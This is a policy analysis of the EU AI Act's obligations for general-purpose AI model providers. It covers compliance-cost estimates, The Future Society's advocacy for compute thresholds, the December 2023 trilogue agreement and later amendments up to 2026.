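In November, DigitalEurope put the cost of compliance for a firm of 50 people at over €300,000. That is a lot for such a firm, more than 7.5 percent of its payroll if each employee costs €80,000 a year. But the figure covers the Act's product rules, and it is probably based on the same €330,000 quality management system that The Future Society took from the Commission. Exempting model developers from Article 28b might even have raised this cost, since the article required them to give downstream companies the documentation those companies needed for their own compliance. Only a small firm that both trained a model and sold a high-risk product would have had to pay for complying with both the model rules and the product rules.

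DigitalEurope has continued to focus on product costs since then. Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry* reports its later estimate that a company of about 50 people developing an AI-based product would pay €320,000 to €600,000 at first, then up to €150,000 a year. DigitalEurope's own research on small companies was limited in 2023. Its *Sandboxing the AI Act* (2023) drew on interviews with nine start-ups and smaller firms that the group had selected itself.

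Cost estimates for the Act had been misinterpreted before. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, took a 17 percent cost estimate from a study for the Commission, treated it as overhead on all AI spending, and announced a cost of more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS (2021), the Brussels think tank whose researchers had worked on the study, objected that the 17 percent was an upper bound. It did not account for what companies would do anyway. The Future Society allowed generously for this, which is one reason its percentages are much lower.

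### Evidence since 2023

Nobody seems to have published a reply to the institute's calculation, and there is little hard evidence to check it against. Duties for GPAI providers took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, according to RPC's *Navigating the AI Act*. Providers therefore had a year to comply slowly or cheaply without risking a Commission fine.

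The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), written to support changes to the Act, describes evidence of compliance costs as "otherwise limited", so officials surveyed companies that had promised to follow parts of the Act early, and 44 responded. In answer to one question, 60 percent of respondents expected costs to rise by at least a fifth without harmonised standards, and the Commission calculated an average increase of 34 percent from the answers. The question concerned high-risk AI systems, and the companies were predicting costs rather than reporting them, but Article 28b had no harmonised standards either. A 34 percent increase would raise the institute's highest figure from 1.34 to about 1.8 percent.

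*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* provides better evidence on how much of the work is new. It compares the safety measures in a draft of the code with companies' own documents. For most of the measures, at least five companies had already described something relevant. This supports the institute's view that large developers would be paying mainly to formalise existing work, although a published policy does not prove that anyone follows it.

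Smaller developers may not have such policies to build on. The law firm Quinn Emanuel argues that compliance costs are rising significantly for models that cross the Act's compute threshold but are much smaller than the best-known models, and that this makes them less competitive. The 10^24 case has the same weakness.

Training a frontier model has also become more expensive, while a fixed amount of compute has become cheaper as chips have improved. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts individual training programmes for the 2026 frontier in the hundreds of millions of dollars, so a compliance bill of one or two million matters even less there. If compute gets cheaper at the rate Cottier and colleagues assume, the €19.2 million of hardware in the 10^24 case would cost about €7.3 million three years later, while lawyers and auditors would cost as much as before. A fixed threshold therefore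 covers poorer companies over time, and compliance takes a larger share of their money.

### Stricter rules from 10^24

The Future Society recommended binding requirements for models trained with 10^24 operations that were "more stringent" than those under discussion in the trilogue. It presumably meant stricter than the compromise texts of late November, because it had not estimated the cost of anything beyond Article 28b. It expressed "great confidence that this would not hinder innovation" or weaken the Brussels effect, the tendency of foreign companies to adopt EU rules worldwide.

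The calculation is good evidence against the claim that companies building models like GPT-4 could not afford to test and document them. At 10^25 operations and above, the conclusion would change only if the duties the institute left out cost many times more than the ones it priced.

The case is much weaker at 10^24. The six companies in the institute's count could pay, but the next one to reach that level might have had a few dozen employees and rented chips. Such a company's costs would probably be at least double the estimated 1.34 percent.

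Even if the percentage is correct, it does not measure the effect on innovation. Developers may also worry about launch dates, changes in the regulator's position and the size of fines, and any of these could lead investors to put their money elsewhere. But hospitals and banks may be more willing to buy a model that outsiders have tested. The Future Society measured none of these effects, so its "great confidence" about innovation goes well beyond its evidence. It did have good grounds for saying that the direct cost would be small for the companies then at the frontier.

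## The December 2023 agreement and how it compares with what The Future Society asked for

The final trilogue opened at 3 p.m. on Wednesday 6 December 2023. Negotiators settled the rules on foundation models, at least provisionally, in a 22-hour first sitting. They returned on Friday, argued mainly about facial recognition and policing, and reached a deal shortly before midnight, after more than 37 hours of talks in total.

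Agence Europe wrote that Parliament's approach to models "seems to have prevailed". That is true on the main question, since the duties are binding, but Parliament gave up its aim of applying the same duties to every provider. *After more than 32 hours of discussions, Europe’s co-legislators are pulling out*, an earlier Agence Europe bulletin, is more precise. It placed the agreement close to the Commission's November compromise, which lay between the Spanish presidency's tiers and the codes of conduct that France, Germany and Italy wanted.

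### Two levels of duty

Article 53 of the adopted Act covers all providers of GPAI models. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, providers must keep technical documentation that authorities can request, and give companies that build on their models the information they need. They must also adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training content.

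Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or others with an equivalent impact. These providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware against attack. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP).

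The imaginary company that plans a run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations would therefore face both sets of duties. It would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will cross the threshold. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the deal, it could then argue that its model does not pose systemic risks. The six-person firm that builds a recruitment tool on the model would get documentation from the company. If the firm fine-tunes the model, it may become a provider itself, but its duties should cover only the changes it made.

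The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on test results, the number of users or the model's access to tools. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The power to designate models partly addresses Google's objection that a compute rule would miss small but dangerous ones. But the Commission has to identify such a model first, whereas the provider of a model above the 10^25 threshold must report it.

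In *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act*, Bommasani, Hau and colleagues counted 25 requirements in the final text and found that most of them are disclosures. For models below the 10^25 threshold, the only requirement that isn't a disclosure concerns copyright. In August 2024 they used Epoch's estimates to list eight models, from seven developers, that would meet the threshold. One was Mistral Large, so within eight months of the deal the heavier duties applied, at least on paper, to a European start-up.

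Open-source models have a partial exemption. If a developer releases a model under a free and open licence and publishes its weights (the trained parameters), its architecture and information on its use, the developer does not have to prepare the documentation for authorities and downstream companies. It must still produce the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Because nobody can recall weights after people have downloaded them, providers of these models may, according to the Commission, have to deal with the risks before release.

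A provider that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. Bommasani and colleagues note that Parliament had asked for 2 percent or €10 million. For a company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, about 15 times The Future Society's estimate of the cost of complying for a model trained with 10^25 operations.

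### The codes that survived

The Act kept the Commission's codes of practice rather than the codes of conduct that the three governments had wanted. The duties themselves are binding, so a provider that refuses to sign a code, or signs and later leaves, still has to comply and would have to show the Commission another adequate way of doing so.

The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises GPAI models, can take a signatory's adherence to the code into account when it monitors compliance, and the company's commitments can count in its favour when the Commission sets a fine. But signing doesn't give the company a presumption of conformity, under which it would be treated as compliant until someone proved otherwise.

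For models trained with less than 10^25 FLOPs, the final rules are closer to the non-paper than the argument over codes suggests. Both consist mostly of documentation. The non-paper's approach was more open in one respect, because its model cards would have been public. Most of the Act's documentation goes to officials and downstream companies, and Bommasani and colleagues found that the GPAI rules require only one public disclosure, the training summary. The governments had left out the copyright duties and any early prospect of a fine.

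### The three positions compared

The Future Society's requests in the table come from its September blueprint, Nick Moës's statements that autumn and the institute's December cost study.

| | Non-paper | The Future Society | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Compulsory model cards, with other commitments in a code | Binding duties | Binding duties |
| Tiers | One standard for all models | Two for models, one for generative AI systems | Two for models |
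| Threshold | None | Training compute, with stricter rules from 10^24 | Presumption above 10^25, plus designation |
| External evaluation | None, though a body could check model cards | Outside experts examine models | Providers may evaluate their own models |
| Sanctions | None at first | Enforcement measures, with no fines named in the blueprint's summary | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
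| Role of codes | Replace most duties | No substitute for binding rules | Help to show compliance |

The Future Society got binding duties, tiers and a compute threshold, but the threshold was 10^25 operations, ten times what it had wanted. It had counted ten private models at or above 10^24 operations. Only two of those were above 10^25, one from OpenAI and one, still to be confirmed, from Inflection, so the higher threshold left the other eight with the basic duties.

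External evaluation was the other large loss. Article 28b had called for independent experts to take part in evaluating models, and the Spanish presidency's early November draft had included audits, but the agreement dropped both requirements. Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with the Digital Services Act, which gives outside researchers a right of access. Under the AI Act, a company can meet its evaluation duty with its own staff, which is roughly the arrangement Moës had compared to students grading their own homework. The comparison is no longer quite fair, because the AI Office can examine the results.

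The blueprint's bottom tier has a rough counterpart in Article 50 of the Act, which requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output as machine-made. Parliament had already asked for something similar in June, before the blueprint appeared.

### Reactions to the deal

It is unclear what The Future Society thought of the outcome. The institute does not appear in *European Civil Society on the AI Act deal*, the European AI & Society Fund's collection of responses, but the Fund mostly collected the views of groups it finances. The December study suggests that the institute would have found the upper tier too small, since it had dismissed some of the proposals then under discussion for their "unreasonably high thresholds".

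Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, made that criticism two days after the deal. In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, Hacker (2023) welcomed the duties for systemic-risk models but called the minimum standards for all other models "extremely toothless". He argued that models in the range of 10^24 operations, such as GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard, already posed risks to safety and cybersecurity. He wanted the Commission to lower the threshold to 10^24 and lawmakers to require cybersecurity, red-teaming and safeguards against illegal output for every model.

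His main argument, drawn from economics, is that the law should place a duty on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. One developer can correct a fault in a model once, while a thousand downstream companies would each have to work around it. This is a good argument for duties on developers, and it does not depend on the developer's size. It is less helpful for choosing a threshold, because testing every small model also costs money and many of them will have few users.

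For that cost, Hacker cited The Future Society's finding of roughly 1 percent at 10^24 FLOP and concluded that everyone, "including Mistral, Aleph Alpha etc.", could afford basic safety practices. But that figure assumed half of OpenAI's payroll, so it is much weaker evidence about those two firms than he implied.

Two days after the deal, Mistral released the weights of Mixtral 8x7B, a fairly small model that matched or beat GPT-3.5 on many tests. In *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Hacker used it to show that capable models were getting smaller. The developer of an open model below the threshold has to provide only the copyright policy and the summary, unless the Commission designates the model. Hacker proposed banning the full release of models trained with about 10^23 operations or more and offering them through controlled access instead, because users can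 strip the safety features from a model they have downloaded. His proposal goes much further than anything The Future Society is known to have asked for, and it would have directly hurt Mistral's business.

Civil society groups had related complaints. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties pointed out that only GPT-4 was then known to exceed the threshold, since Google had not published a figure for Gemini.

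Industry associations objected that the rules went too far. In a statement dated 7 December, DOT Europe (2023) regretted a "significant departure" from an Act built around the risks of particular uses. Fortune (2023) reported that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple, warned that the Act's strict obligations would slow innovation and drive European AI companies away. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, a think tank partly funded by large technology companies, said lawmakers should have paused until they understood what they were regulating. Commissioner Breton (2023) had by then called the Act a "launchpad" for European start-ups.

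DOT Europe was right that the deal changed the Commission's original design. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* replies that the Act is still based on risk, because some risks of very capable models aren't tied to any one use. It adds that the duty to pass information downstream resembles the cooperation that the 2021 proposal already expected of suppliers. That comparison is persuasive for documentation, but it doesn't cover the new duties to evaluate a model and reduce its risks.

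The same analysis found a more awkward problem in how the agreed text defined systemic risk. The text defined it as risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", which were themselves defined by comparison with the most advanced models. But developers had already seen most of the dangers listed for GPT-4, including bias and false statements, in smaller models. A provider could therefore argue that these dangers are not specific to the most advanced models and so do not count as systemic risks.

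### From the deal to late 2026

A version of that dispute arose while independent experts were drafting the code of practice, with input from nearly 1,000 interested parties. In March 2025, eight of the Act's negotiators complained to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, that the draft made it voluntary for providers of systemic-risk models to assess many risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The eight included the Parliament's rapporteur Brando Benifei, Carme Artigas, who had represented the Spanish presidency, and Axel Voss.

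The lawmakers argued that the drafters had confused the question of which models have systemic risk with the question of which risks providers must assess. A model's capability or reach determines whether it has systemic risk, and if it does, its provider must assess all the systemic risks that the Act names, including those to fundamental rights and society as a whole. They added that only legislation can settle the essential rules, so a code could not narrow them. The three governments had failed to replace the law with a code, but whoever writes the code still has much influence over what the law requires in practice.

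The Future Society worked on the same text. *Closing the Gap*, which it describes as a preliminary analysis of the third draft, recommended improvements in five areas. The institute had moved from debating whether binding rules should exist to debating what companies must do under them.

The Commission and the member states have since confirmed the finished code as an adequate way to show compliance, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all GPAI providers, and its safety and security chapter is only for those with systemic-risk models. The Commission also lists the 10^25 threshold as under review, and can change it by a delegated act without reopening the whole law. It could still lower the threshold to the 10^24 that Hacker and The Future Society wanted. It could also raise it, and has a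 reason to, because training runs are growing and the threshold is meant to single out the most advanced models.

Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market when the duties began to apply in August 2025 into compliance (Dipshan, *‘General Purpose’ AI Providers Must Now Comply With EU AI Act*). The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, too short a time to show how strictly it will use them, particularly while older models are still in their grace period.

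Lawmakers amended the Act shortly before those powers began in August 2026. Parliament voted for the amendments on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and they entered into force on 27 July. The law firm Steptoe notes that they do not suspend or postpone the GPAI duties.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones the rules on high-risk uses until December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products, because standards and national authorities were not ready. For now, the EU has enforceable rules on models, while most of its rules on high-risk uses do not yet apply, which is the reverse of what the three governments wanted in 2023. The rules on models were easier to start, perhaps because they concern few companies and a single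 regulator.

The regulation also removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code and give it "general validity" across the EU. Hacker had called that power an excellent development that would create safe harbours for companies. Lawmakers reasoned that formal approval was unnecessary because the codes have "limited legal effect". Providers can still rely on a code that has passed the adequacy assessment.

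Another change extends the AI Office's supervision beyond models to many AI systems, where companies in the same group developed both. The same officials can therefore deal with a chatbot and the model inside it, which the three governments had wanted the law to treat separately.

### Evidence of influence

Hacker, an academic, gave The Future Society the clearest credit. Within days of the publication of its cost study, he called the study "very useful" and took from it both the cost of compliance and the number of models above each threshold. But he wrote after the deal, to argue for the lower threshold that negotiators had just declined to adopt.

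*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* attributes the idea of regulating capable models by compute to the "Center for AI Governance", presumably the British research organisation usually known as GovAI. It also mentions a well-known July 2023 paper that suggested a compute threshold of 10^26. The Future Society's September blueprint would therefore be one of several sources from which the Spanish presidency could have taken the idea.

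The timing is consistent with some influence, since the Spanish presidency's three-tier plan was circulating within a month of the blueprint. But the presidency's third tier depended on the number of users, while the blueprint had a tier for generative AI systems of any size. Google (2023) described tiers as a way to bring the positions of the Council and Parliament together, and a presidency looking for a compromise could have arrived at tiers on its own.

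By late November, official drafts already contained most of the final structure, including the Spanish presidency's extra duties for the most powerful models and the Commission's codes of practice. The Future Society's cost study appeared after these drafts, so it could at most have helped to defend them in the last days before the agreement.

Many others also defended requirements on foundation models. On 1 December, Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre at Stanford University, listed supporters including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the main European alliance of small digital companies. The Future Society is not on the list, but the list gives only examples.

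The Stanford researchers, who had extensive contact with EU legislators, also proposed two tiers and a set of disclosures much like those in the final Act. But their proposal based the upper tier on a model's market impact, and on this point the Act is closer to The Future Society's blueprint. The deal resembles what both groups wanted, as well as what Spain and the Commission wanted, so resemblance alone doesn't prove that any of them influenced it. A negotiator's account, or a draft that used The Future Society's wording, would be much better evidence.
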